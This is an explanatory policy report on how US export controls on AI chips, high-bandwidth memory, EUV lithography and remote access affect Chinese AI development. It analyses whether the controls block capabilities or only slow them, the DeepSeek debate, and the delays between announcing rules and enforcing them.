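# How AI chip export controls slow capability development: outright barriers, cumulative constraints and time lags

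## What the controls restrict and what AI developers use chips for

Export controls on AI chips are government rules that require companies to get permission before selling certain computing hardware, or the means of making it, to buyers in certain countries. The United States has the most extensive controls, aimed chiefly at China. They began on 7 October 2022 with restrictions on advanced chips and the items needed to manufacture them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), says the aim is to limit how much compute companies headquartered in China can obtain for frontier AI models. Compute is the computing power used to build and run AI systems, and a frontier model is one of the most capable models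 at a given date.

An export control on AI chips might stop China from reaching a capability at all, or it might mean that China reaches it later, at a higher price and on a smaller scale. Distinguishing these outcomes and estimating the length of any delay requires some knowledge of the hardware, how AI companies use their compute, and what each rule covers.

### The chip

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple arithmetic operations at once, which is most of what training or running a neural network involves. The usual reference point is the H100, which the American company Nvidia began shipping in late 2022. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, it contains one logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the die with data. *Chip Specifications*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the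 H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that is accurate enough for much AI work. The chip holds 80 gigabytes of memory and can read from it at 3.35 terabytes a second.

Large models need many such chips working together. An H100 exchanges data with the other seven chips in its server at 450 gigabytes a second, and with chips in other servers at about a ninth of that speed. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates a price of roughly $25,000 a chip, based on figures Nvidia's chief executive gave for the whole H100 and H200 generation.

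### Four uses of compute

AI developers use compute in four ways. They run experiments, often at small scale, to find out which ideas work. They use existing models to generate training data for new ones. They carry out the final training run, which produces the model they release. After the release, they need chips for inference, which means running the model to answer users.

The final training run, the usual focus when people discuss what a model cost, is a small part of what developers spend on computing for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of final runs with total R&D compute spending at three companies. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs took 9.6 percent of about $5 billion. At two much smaller Chinese developers, which disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares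 were 22.6 percent (MiniMax, of $141 million) and 12.3 percent (Z.ai, of $216 million). These estimates are highly uncertain. Much of MiniMax's figure rests on a guess about a single model family, Hailuo, and without it the share drops to about 12 percent. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation performed than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

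Serving users is also a large expense. Epoch AI, the research group that published Denain and Wu's analysis, estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. It puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at about $2.7 billion for inference and $4.1 billion for training models.

A shortage of chips affects these uses differently. Denain and Wu convert the size of a training run into chip-hours by dividing its operations by the speed that chips reach in practice. They put that speed at 15 to 35 percent of the peak for the main phase of training. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, on chips that reach a quarter of the H100's peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, needs about 11 million chip-hours. That takes 47 days on 10,000 chips or 15 months on 1,000, so a developer with few chips can still finish if it can wait. Chatbot users expect answers quickly, so in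 serving, a shortage limits how many people can use the model or how long the model can work on each request.

A developer that is short of chips can also put most of its compute into one large final training run and cut back on experiments or on serving users, so one impressive model is weak evidence that its maker has plenty of compute. Companies behind the frontier can skip some experiments by learning from others what works. They can also train on the answers of a more capable model, a practice known as distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had drawn more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. If companies behind the frontier do run fewer experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax's share fits that prediction but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

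### Counting in H100-equivalents

AI chips differ so much in power that a count of units means little, so analysts express each chip as a multiple of the H100. You et al. define an H100-equivalent by peak 8-bit operations per second, so a chip with half the H100's peak speed counts as 0.5. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two thirds. The Ascend 910C, the stronger of the two main AI chips that the Chinese company Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025, counts as roughly 0.8 on their assumptions about its speed. Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip designed for sale in China, counts for far less. The H200, which uses the same logic die as the H100, has over six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. A thousand H20s therefore amount to fewer than 170 H100-equivalents.

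The unit does not account for memory, so an H100 and an H200 count the same, although the H200 has faster memory and more of it (141 gigabytes to the H100's 80). Memory speed matters because a chip can only calculate with data that has reached its arithmetic units. Memory bandwidth is the maximum rate at which data can move between those units and the chip's memory. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* treats it as an important but neglected part of comparing Chinese and Western hardware. Bandwidth matters most in inference. A language model produces its answer in small pieces, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each piece, which often leaves the arithmetic units idle.

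In November 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that covers memory and communication between chips as well as speed. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) combined this index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity to serve AI agents had grown 4.6-fold over a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips are therefore better at serving than their H100-equivalents suggest. A country confined to older chips may be further behind in serving users than the ratio of H100-equivalents implies, though a chip with modest arithmetic speed and ample memory would have the opposite effect.

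Counts in H100-equivalents also leave out networking. Nvidia's H800, an earlier chip for the Chinese market, has the H100's peak speed and counts as a full H100-equivalent, but it exchanges data with other chips more slowly, so Denain and Wu assumed that developers get less out of it. Software also largely determines what fraction of peak speed a developer reaches, and a developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's has to adapt its programs. Denain and Wu put this fraction at 15 to 35 percent for training, a range of more than a factor of two.

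Still, the unit is practical because anyone can calculate it for any chip with a published specification. It is a fair first measure of training capacity and a rougher one of serving capacity. It is also close to the measure in the American rules, "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operand. The H100's total processing performance is about 15,800.

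### What the rules can restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it list controlled items and prohibit their unauthorised export.

A licence requirement means a seller must get permission from BIS before exporting a listed item, re-exporting it from another country or transferring it within one. BIS may review applications case by case, so the requirement is not a ban, but for China it has usually applied a "presumption of denial", meaning it expects to refuse them.

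The controls apply most directly to finished chips. When BIS set its first limits in 2022, Nvidia brought out the A800 and H800 to fit beneath them, and after BIS tightened the limits in 2023, Nvidia brought out the H20. Licence requirements also cover Chinese-headquartered companies that want controlled chips outside China, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in guidance of 31 May. A company that designs its own chips can still face restrictions if a foreign factory has to make them. After Huawei imported logic dies from TSMC, a Taiwanese contract chip manufacturer, or foundry, BIS responded with a rule that foundries must presume an advanced logic chip is restricted unless the designer is approved or specified checks show otherwise.

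The controls restrict high-bandwidth memory separately because a country that makes its own logic dies still needs memory to go with them. You et al. note that Huawei also relied on imported memory. Restricting memory therefore limits how many complete AI chips Chinese firms can produce, however good they are at making the dies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, HBM3e, the type of memory in the H200, cannot be exported to China on its own but can go there inside a licensed H200.

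Chipmaking equipment is a step further back in the supply chain. The most advanced factories use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. A factory that can't buy them keeps the equipment it already has, so restricting equipment does not reduce the country's current stock of AI chips. It limits the number and quality of chips the country can make itself in later years.

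The fourth object is remote access, which means renting chips in another country's data centre. A developer in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November 2026 rule as a way to stop such arrangements from getting around the limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one.

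### The main US rules, 2022 to 2026

The table draws on BIS's published rules, including *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* for memory and equipment. It also draws on Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* for October 2023. For the H20, it also uses You and colleagues and the Institute for Progress' *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025).

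| Date | What the US restricted or allowed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| October 2023 (chip rule in force 17 November) | Restricted more chips, including the A800 and H800, and sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory sold separately, and further chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | Restricted advanced chips that foundries make for designers who have not passed checks |
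| April 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20 to China |
| By October 2025 | Allowed the H20 again, under licence and in limited quantities |
| December 2025 | Opened the way for sales of the H200 to China |
| 15 January 2026 | Allowed case-by-case licences for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips |
| 19 November 2026 | Restricted chips for data centres that give Chinese-headquartered companies significant remote access |

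The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is not included here because BIS never enforced it. The rule would have set up a tiered worldwide licensing system, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not apply it, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

The licence requirement for Nvidia's H200 limits sales to China without banning them. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS kept the requirement and changed only how it judges applications. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, so the limit rises and falls with Nvidia's US sales. Shipments to China also may not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses them remotely. Chinese-headquartered companies that want the same chips for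 use outside China still face a presumption of denial.

The dates in the table are legal dates. The effect on a developer can come much later, because buyers stockpile chips in advance and models take time to finish. The gap between the best American and best Chinese models on a given day does not measure this effect, because Chinese developers might have trailed or led without any controls. Measuring it means naming a capability beforehand and estimating how much later, if at all, the restricted side will reach it under the rule than it would have without the rule.

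## Deciding whether a control blocks a capability or slows it

An export control is an absolute barrier if it keeps a capability out of reach for as long as the control holds. It is a cumulative constraint if the capability stays within reach but the restricted side has less compute each year than it otherwise would, and the shortfall builds up. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim on two strong models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says that export controls "impose cumulative constraints rather than creating absolute barriers".

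A claim that a control prevents Chinese developers from building a certain kind of model is wrong if they build one. The model's existence does little to settle a claim that the control makes them build it later, pay more for it or serve fewer people with it. Testing that claim also requires knowing when the model arrived, what it cost and how many people could use it.

Heim and Sihao Huang had made a related argument in January 2025, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk that controls can affect a whole ecosystem more easily than an individual training run. A single run can need relatively few chips. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a number that a company can buy, stockpile or rent. A national AI industry needs enough chips for many developers at once, their experiments and all their users, and it needs more every year. *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the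 Case for Export Controls* (2025), from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, likewise describes the aim as limiting China's total training resources more than stopping particular projects.

Heim and Huang estimated that AI companies typically use 60 to 80 percent of their compute to run finished models (inference). That looks high for a frontier developer, since Epoch AI's estimates put inference at roughly a quarter of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024. But the argument does not depend on the higher figure, because most research compute also goes to things other than the final training run. A shortage also affects some uses more than others. Heim and Huang expected it to hinder mass surveillance, which requires running models on a huge scale, much more than an application with a single user.

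### Four questions about a control

Whether a control is a barrier or a constraint depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Is there a substitute, such as another supplier, a home-made version, smuggled goods or a rental?
2. Can quantity make up for quality, so that many weaker items do the work of a few better ones?
3. Is there a minimum scale below which nobody can reach the capability?
4. Does that minimum fall over time?

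A control blocks a capability outright only if the restricted chips have no substitute, using more of the weaker chips does not help, and the minimum needed for the capability never falls to the level the restricted side can reach. If any of these conditions fails, the control may still delay the capability for a long time, but not permanently.

The minimum compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls as developers find more efficient ways to train models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two consequences. Under the "access effect", more developers can reach a given level of performance. Under the "performance effect", every developer gets better performance from the compute it already has. In the paper's illustration, the developer with the most compute reaches a capability first, and by the time a developer with a moderate budget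 reaches it, the leader has a more advanced one. Greater efficiency can therefore remove a barrier to one capability without closing the gap between developers.

### EUV machines

The control on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines comes closest to an absolute barrier among the controls on China. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell one of these machines to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as the chipmaker SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes how US officials looked for a way to block the sale themselves. They could require a licence for many foreign-made products if American components made up more than 25 percent of the value, but an audit found that ASML's machine did not reach that level.

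American officials turned to persuasion, holding at least four rounds of talks with Dutch officials. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in June 2019. ASML's export licence expired unused on 30 June. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, he received an intelligence report on the possible consequences of China acquiring the technology. The Dutch government did not renew the licence, and the $150 million machine never went to China. The US ambassador later acknowledged the campaign on the record, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). ASML says it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

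Chinese factories do have deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are older and print less finely than extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) ones. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. The better ones can make 7-nanometre chips with multipatterning, a technique that splits one layer of a circuit over several exposures. (Smaller numbers denote newer generations, with denser circuits.) SMIC has tried to make 5-nanometre chips, but too few of them work for production to be viable. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre ones. More DUV machines would therefore let China make more old-generation chips, but they are a poor replacement for EUV machines in making newer ones.

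The only substitute in prospect is a Chinese EUV machine. Reuters' sources described a prototype in Shenzhen that had generated EUV light since early 2025 but had not made a working chip by that December. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In October 2026 another Chinese company, Langdao Silex, presented a 15-watt EUV light source, which it hopes to commercialise in three to five years. Its power and long-term stability are still major problems, according to Levi Li's *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026). Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable machine within a decade. UBS analysts reached the same conclusion, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this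 decade*.

Commercial production comes long after a prototype makes its first few chips, which explains much of the difference between these dates. AI Futures Project bases its forecast of commercial production on ASML's history. The industry took 23 years to go from starting commercial EUV development in 1997 to 5-nanometre production in 2020. Adding 23 years to 2015 or 2021, two possible starting dates for China's effort, gives 2038 or 2044. Matching the Shenzhen prototype to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008 gives 2037 to 2039. One company's history is weak evidence for a forecast. China's engineers have the advantage of knowing which approach worked, and some used to work for ASML, but China's suppliers of optics and materials have much less experience than ASML's did.

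The same control can be a barrier to one capability and a cumulative constraint on another. The EUV control is a barrier to commercial production of the newest generations of chips, probably for a decade or more. It is a cumulative constraint on AI development, because developers can still train capable models on 7-nanometre or foreign chips, but the lack of EUV machines leaves them with fewer and weaker domestic chips every year.

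AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) estimates how far the barrier has held China back by considering what would have happened if the 2019 sale had gone through. SMIC would probably have bought many more machines with state support, and could have become the largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. This is conjecture about what SMIC would have done with machines it never received, but the assumption that the first sale could have gone ahead is well supported, because SMIC had placed an order and the Dutch government had approved it.

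### Finished chips

Finished chips have many substitutes. Chinese developers have used weaker Nvidia chips designed for their market, Huawei's chips and smuggled chips. They could also rent chips abroad until the November 2026 rule, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains.

Buyers can also compensate for weaker chips by combining more of them, at a higher cost. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls do not themselves prevent this. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) compares chips by processing performance per dollar. Nvidia's B300, the company's fastest chip in 2025, offered 5.16 times as much performance per dollar as the H20, the strongest chip Nvidia could sell in China before Washington moved to allow sales of the H200. A buyer limited to H20s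 would therefore pay about five times as much for the same peak performance, before the additional cost of electricity and of connecting so many chips.

The minimum scale for training is soft, because a developer with fewer chips can take longer, and it falls as training becomes more efficient. By this test the restrictions on finished chips are a cumulative constraint, and the record up to mid-2025 is consistent with that. AI Frontiers concluded that restrictions on chipmaking tools had significantly slowed China's chip industry, while restrictions on chips had not seriously slowed the improvement of its models. The comparison is not entirely fair, because EUV machines had been blocked for three years before the first chip rule.

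### How a shortage can become a temporary barrier

A developer with too few chips can train a model for longer, but only up to a point. Heim and Huang observed that China was still using data centres built before the restrictions, with tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building data centres for hundreds of thousands. They argued that the controls would significantly affect China's frontier developers if the next generation of models needed 100,000 chips for training.

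On the assumptions that Denain and Wu used, a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take 100,000 H100s about 15 months, and 10,000 H100s nearly 13 years. Nobody would start a 13-year run, because better chips and methods would make it obsolete long before it finished. A developer with 10,000 chips therefore cannot, in practice, train a model that needs that much compute, even though no rule forbids it. The same shortage of chips would only delay a smaller model.

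The barrier lasts until the developer has collected enough chips or the requirement has fallen far enough. Lin and Heim cite a historical rate at which the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in two years. By then, developers with 100,000 chips could use the same improvements to train a stronger model.

Whether a control blocks a model also depends on whose chips are counted. A model that no Chinese company could train alone may still be possible if the government or a few large companies pool their chips for one run and accept that other work will suffer. The 100,000-chip case applies only if models come to need that many chips, but Heim and Huang expected the controls to limit deployment, company growth and the production of synthetic training data even if they never do.

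### Why a fixed threshold becomes stricter

A rule that restricts chips above a certain performance can have a growing effect even if the rule stays the same, because the restricted chips improve while the permitted ones do not. Del Sozzo et al. found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chip has grown by about 69 percent a year, doubling roughly every 16 months. At that rate, a permitted chip that equals the best on the market when a rule takes effect has about a third of the best chip's speed after two years, and an eighth after four.

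Del Sozzo et al. also calculated the gap that actual US rules allow. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of its connections to other chips, so Nvidia could still sell China the H800. By 2025 the B300 had 3.54 times the processing performance of the best chip allowed under that rule. Under stricter thresholds, the best permitted chip was the H20 and the ratio was 23.6. Del Sozzo et al. take these thresholds from the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, which was never enforced, but they date from October 2023. Allowing the H200 brings the ratio back to 3.54, because the H200 and the H800 have the same peak processing performance.

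These ratios compare single chips, so they do not measure the compute gap between two countries, which also depends on how many chips each has. They also leave out memory, where the H20 is relatively strong. Heim and Huang considered the H20 highly capable for running frontier models, though much less so for training them.

FAI adds that a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and reach users, so a threshold set in 2023 would have excluded little at first. Buyers had also stockpiled chips. The effect should grow as those chips need replacing and American companies install hardware that China cannot buy.

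Keeping a threshold fixed is a political choice. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States should seek "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats this statement as a motive for the controls that followed. A fixed threshold suits that aim. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later held that controls "should evolve with changes in technology", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. When BIS (2026) opened the way for the H200, it offered case-by-case review to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. If BIS keeps those limits fixed, the gap will start to widen again from the new level.

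A higher ceiling adds compute only if the chips arrive. Tang and Tran (2026) judged in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that H200 sales would help Chinese companies make up for their shortage in the short term. But by mid-May 2026 Chinese companies had not bought any H200s because Beijing objected, according to a commentary from Brookings, a US think tank. In November Nvidia stopped all AI chip sales to China despite having US approval (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Part of China's shortage in 2026 therefore resulted from decisions in Beijing, so attributing all of it to US controls overstates their effect.

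### What DeepSeek's models showed

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained V3, a model at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, for $5.6 million. In January 2025 it released R1, which reasons at length before answering and was offered at a small fraction of the price of OpenAI's equivalent. Critics of the controls took the two models as evidence that restricting chips does not work or makes matters worse.

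Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that smuggling and remote access had already weakened the controls, but that the more fundamental problem was that "scarcity fosters innovation". Engineers with plentiful compute have little reason to economise, but Chinese engineers had to, and they found methods that their American counterparts had not looked for. On this view, the controls may have accelerated Chinese AI, and once China can make its own advanced chips, it will have both the hardware and the efficient methods.

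The argument depends on DeepSeek having told the truth about its hardware. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) found no technical evidence that the company had evaded the controls. The researchers could not confirm how many chips DeepSeek used, but calculated that its methods would allow the efficiency it reported on H800s. But they thought DeepSeek had probably used distillation, in which case some of its efficiency came from compute that another company had paid for. They also agreed with the critics that such controls can push a rival to innovate in ways that reduce the American advantage.

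Lin and Heim replied that efficiency gains are normal in AI development, including at American companies, so a cheaper model from China is unsurprising if controls act as a cumulative constraint. Scarcity may encourage efficiency, they said, but it also leaves less compute for running experiments and applying the results at scale. They added that controls take time to work. DeepSeek had acquired a cluster of 10,000 A100s, an earlier Nvidia chip, before the restrictions, and the H800s it used for V3 complied with the first rules.

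The first reply is logically correct. V3 and R1 show that the 2022 controls did not absolutely block models of that quality, but they leave open whether DeepSeek would have done better, or sooner, with more chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought so, and said the company's main problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. But the H800 was close enough to the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes that V3 barely tested the chip restrictions. That weakens the critics' case, and it also means defenders can't cite V3 as evidence that controls work.

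The reply about experiments is less secure. Lin and Heim argue that if scarcity produced better innovation, startups with little compute would lead the field. But the leading companies also have more money, staff and data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides better evidence, which favours the critics. Barnett listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the main phase of training, that were used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, and estimated from the original papers how much compute each had taken to develop. Either a limit of eight H100s or a limit equal to the compute used to train the 2019 model GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them. Barnett concluded that export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states because they already had enough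 hardware.

Barnett's estimates count only published experiments. They omit failed attempts, the secret methods of closed developers, and much of the work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. The hardware behind a typical innovation has roughly doubled each year and on that trend would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028, which would still be within reach of a large Chinese company. His results cast doubt on the claim that chip scarcity prevents discoveries, but a developer with fewer chips could still gain less from those discoveries.

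Chip scarcity accelerated Chinese AI only if the gain in efficiency exceeded the loss of compute and American developers failed to copy the more efficient methods. DeepSeek published its methods in detail, so companies with far more chips could use them too. Brookings showed that the controls may have encouraged useful work, but not that this work more than made up for the missing chips.

### Putting a date on "not yet"

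In early 2025, defenders of the controls could reasonably reply that the controls needed time to work. But if they give that reply indefinitely, no evidence could count against the controls, because each strong Chinese model could be attributed to an old chip stockpile or a loophole that the US had only just closed. Defenders should therefore say by what date they expect the controls to have a visible effect.

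FAI identified 2025 to 2027 as the likely turning point in AI capabilities and expected the American hardware lead to compound. AI Frontiers wrote in July 2025 that the gap in access to chips could grow "over the next year or two", allowing American companies to train significantly better systems, though it noted that the trend over the previous three years had gone the other way. The end of 2027 is a fair deadline for judging both predictions, because more than four years will have passed since the October 2023 rule, long enough for a new generation of chips to reach users and for much of the old stock to need replacing.

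The test compares the ratio of American to Chinese compute, including chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent, and the capability lag in months in January 2025 with the same figures at the deadline. If the ratio has grown and the lag has shrunk, that is strong evidence against the view that a shortage of compute holds back Chinese models. If the ratio has grown and the lag is unchanged, the view is weaker but still tenable, because Lin and Heim claimed only that controls could help to "maintain or increase" the gap. Chinese developers might also have caught up without the controls, but anyone who argues this should say beforehand how quickly they would have expected it to happen. A growing ratio and a longer lag would support the view. If the ratio has not grown, the controls have failed to keep chips from China, and the lag is weak evidence about the importance of compute.

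Serving capacity needs a separate check, because Chinese companies might match the best American models and still be unable to offer them to as many people or at a similar price. The controls would then have limited the use of AI in China without delaying China's best models, a smaller effect than most of their supporters hoped for.

Several excuses should be ruled out in advance. Heim and Huang point out that American companies keep their best models private, so public comparisons may understate the lag. That is a reason to compare both sides' models by the same kind of date, but it doesn't justify assuming a hidden lead large enough to support the argument. If Chinese developers keep up through distillation, the chip controls have still failed to hold them back. Anyone who thinks the period should restart with the remote-access rule of November 2026 needs to give a new deadline too.

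Critics of the controls should also give a date for their predictions. Del Sozzo et al. see little evidence that any performance gap from the controls will last "for long", and cite Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery, which failed to stop the technology from spreading to the United States and continental Europe before Britain abolished them in the mid-nineteenth century. But a control can fail in the long run and still cause years of delay, which may be all that its supporters want. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also predicts that controls alone will "largely fail" to slow Chinese AI. If scarcity speeds China up, the lag should shrink while the compute ratio grows. The end of 2027 is as fair a deadline for that prediction as for its opposite.

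## Measuring the time between a rule's announcement and its enforcement

Anyone who gives an export control a few years to work has to decide when those years began. The date on the rule is often the wrong choice, because buyers may have stocked up beforehand or sellers may have found a product that the rule does not cover. Five events are worth dating separately:

1. The first press report, when buyers learn that a restriction is coming and can start stocking up.
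2. Publication, when everyone learns the exact terms.
3. Legal effect, when sellers have to comply.
4. Correction, when officials close a gap through which supply had continued.
5. Exhaustion, when buyers have used up what they bought earlier.

Some controls lack one of these events, and a rule can take effect before exporters have to comply with it. The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but compliance was not required until 120 days after publication, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). In May, as that period was ending, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

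Stocks of components and finished chips also run out differently. Huawei uses up a memory stack by building it into a chip, but a finished chip works for years, so a stock of them shrinks only as chips fail or become too slow to be worth running.

### The H800

US officials expected the October 2022 limits on processing performance and connection speed to leave Chinese customers with the V100, a much slower Nvidia chip from 2017, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. A chip that stayed under either limit was exempt, but officials assumed Nvidia would need several years to design one.

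They did not know that Nvidia could alter chips it had already made. Its chips contain electrical fuses, which the company can blow to switch off a defective part. Nvidia blew fuses on its A100 to slow the connections, left the processing speed unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. Making the H800 required only minor re-engineering of the H100.

The Commerce Department noticed the mistake within a month, according to Lin and Heim's RAND commentary. Former officials told CSIS that the mistake was clear internally by December 2022. BIS changed the limits in October 2023, and the new limits took effect on 17 November. Officials therefore took one or two months to notice the mistake and another ten or eleven to publish a correction.

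The Institute for Progress (IFP) says the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it, so it would have gone on sale around the end of March 2023. If BIS had acted within three months of recognising the problem, it could have blocked the H800 before Nvidia sold many, if any.

Nobody has published the number of A800s and H800s that went to China. Nvidia reported sales there of more than $9 billion in the year to 31 October 2023, but CSIS notes that the figure includes chips with little use in AI. At roughly $25,000 a chip, even a tenth of that would have bought 36,000 H800s, enough for 17 clusters the size of the one DeepSeek used to train V3. Lin and Heim argue that if the rule had been corrected sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have less than a sixth of the H800's processing performance. That is plausible, though DeepSeek might also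 have bought smuggled chips or rented chips abroad.

Evidence of smuggling also helps date the effect. Before October 2023, Chinese buyers could legally get chips that performed nearly as well as the restricted ones, and CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips from that period. Its industry sources said that large operations were smuggling H100s into China by early 2024. The timing suggests that Chinese buyers first felt a serious shortage after the correction, although journalists may simply have looked harder by then. October 2023 is therefore a better starting date than October 2022 for judging the restrictions on finished chips.

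### High-bandwidth memory

Lin and Heim date the first press reports of a plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory to July 2024, and CSIS dates them to August. BIS enacted the restriction in December. IFP says companies had nearly six months of warning, slightly more than either date implies. For at least four months, Chinese companies knew they would soon lose access to this memory and could still buy it legally. CSIS compares the episode to a compromise in which a government goes ahead with a surprise attack but gives up the surprise.

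Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had used the time to stockpile enough memory for at least a year of its planned production. Most of it came from Samsung, possibly through shell companies. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each in the last few months of 2024, and assumes that 80 percent of them went to Huawei.

On that assumption, Huawei had 10.4 million stacks. Its Ascend 910B chip takes four stacks and the 910C takes eight. Epoch AI also assumes that a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, the step that joins logic dies and memory, so each working 910B uses five stacks on average and each working 910C uses ten. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made roughly 300,000 of the 910B and 610,000 of the 910C, which would have taken 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs.

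Huawei probably preserved some of its memory stock by using memory it smuggled in during 2025. Epoch AI's very uncertain estimate is that the preserved stock is enough for another 150,000 chips. It expects Huawei to use up this stock during 2026, one to two years after the restriction took effect.

The date depends heavily on Huawei's share of the 13 million stacks. If Huawei had received 60 percent instead of 80, it would have entered 2026 with enough stacks for only about 20,000 chips, apart from those that smuggling had let it save. If it had received all of them, it would have had enough for about 540,000.

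Huawei adapted before its stock of high-bandwidth memory ran out. By early 2026 it was mass-producing the Ascend 950PR, which appears to use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. Epoch AI infers that Huawei was saving its scarce high-bandwidth memory for another version of the chip, meant for work that needs to read data faster. A buyer that expects a shortage will ration, so the effects of a control can appear before the stock runs out.

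The December 2024 rule restricted memory exports to China, but Nvidia could still ship the same kind of memory there inside H20 chips until April 2025.

### The chip dies from TSMC

Huawei got its foreign logic dies by evading a rule that was already in force. The United States had cut the company off from TSMC in 2020, and the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 should have kept it cut off. But in 2024 Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had received them all.

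The press revealed the orders in October 2024. BIS responded three months later, on 16 January 2025, with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). This was quicker than the H800 correction, but Huawei already had the dies by then. IFP wrote in 2025 that TSMC could be fined $1 billion. A fine that size might deter similar orders, but it would not recover the dies.

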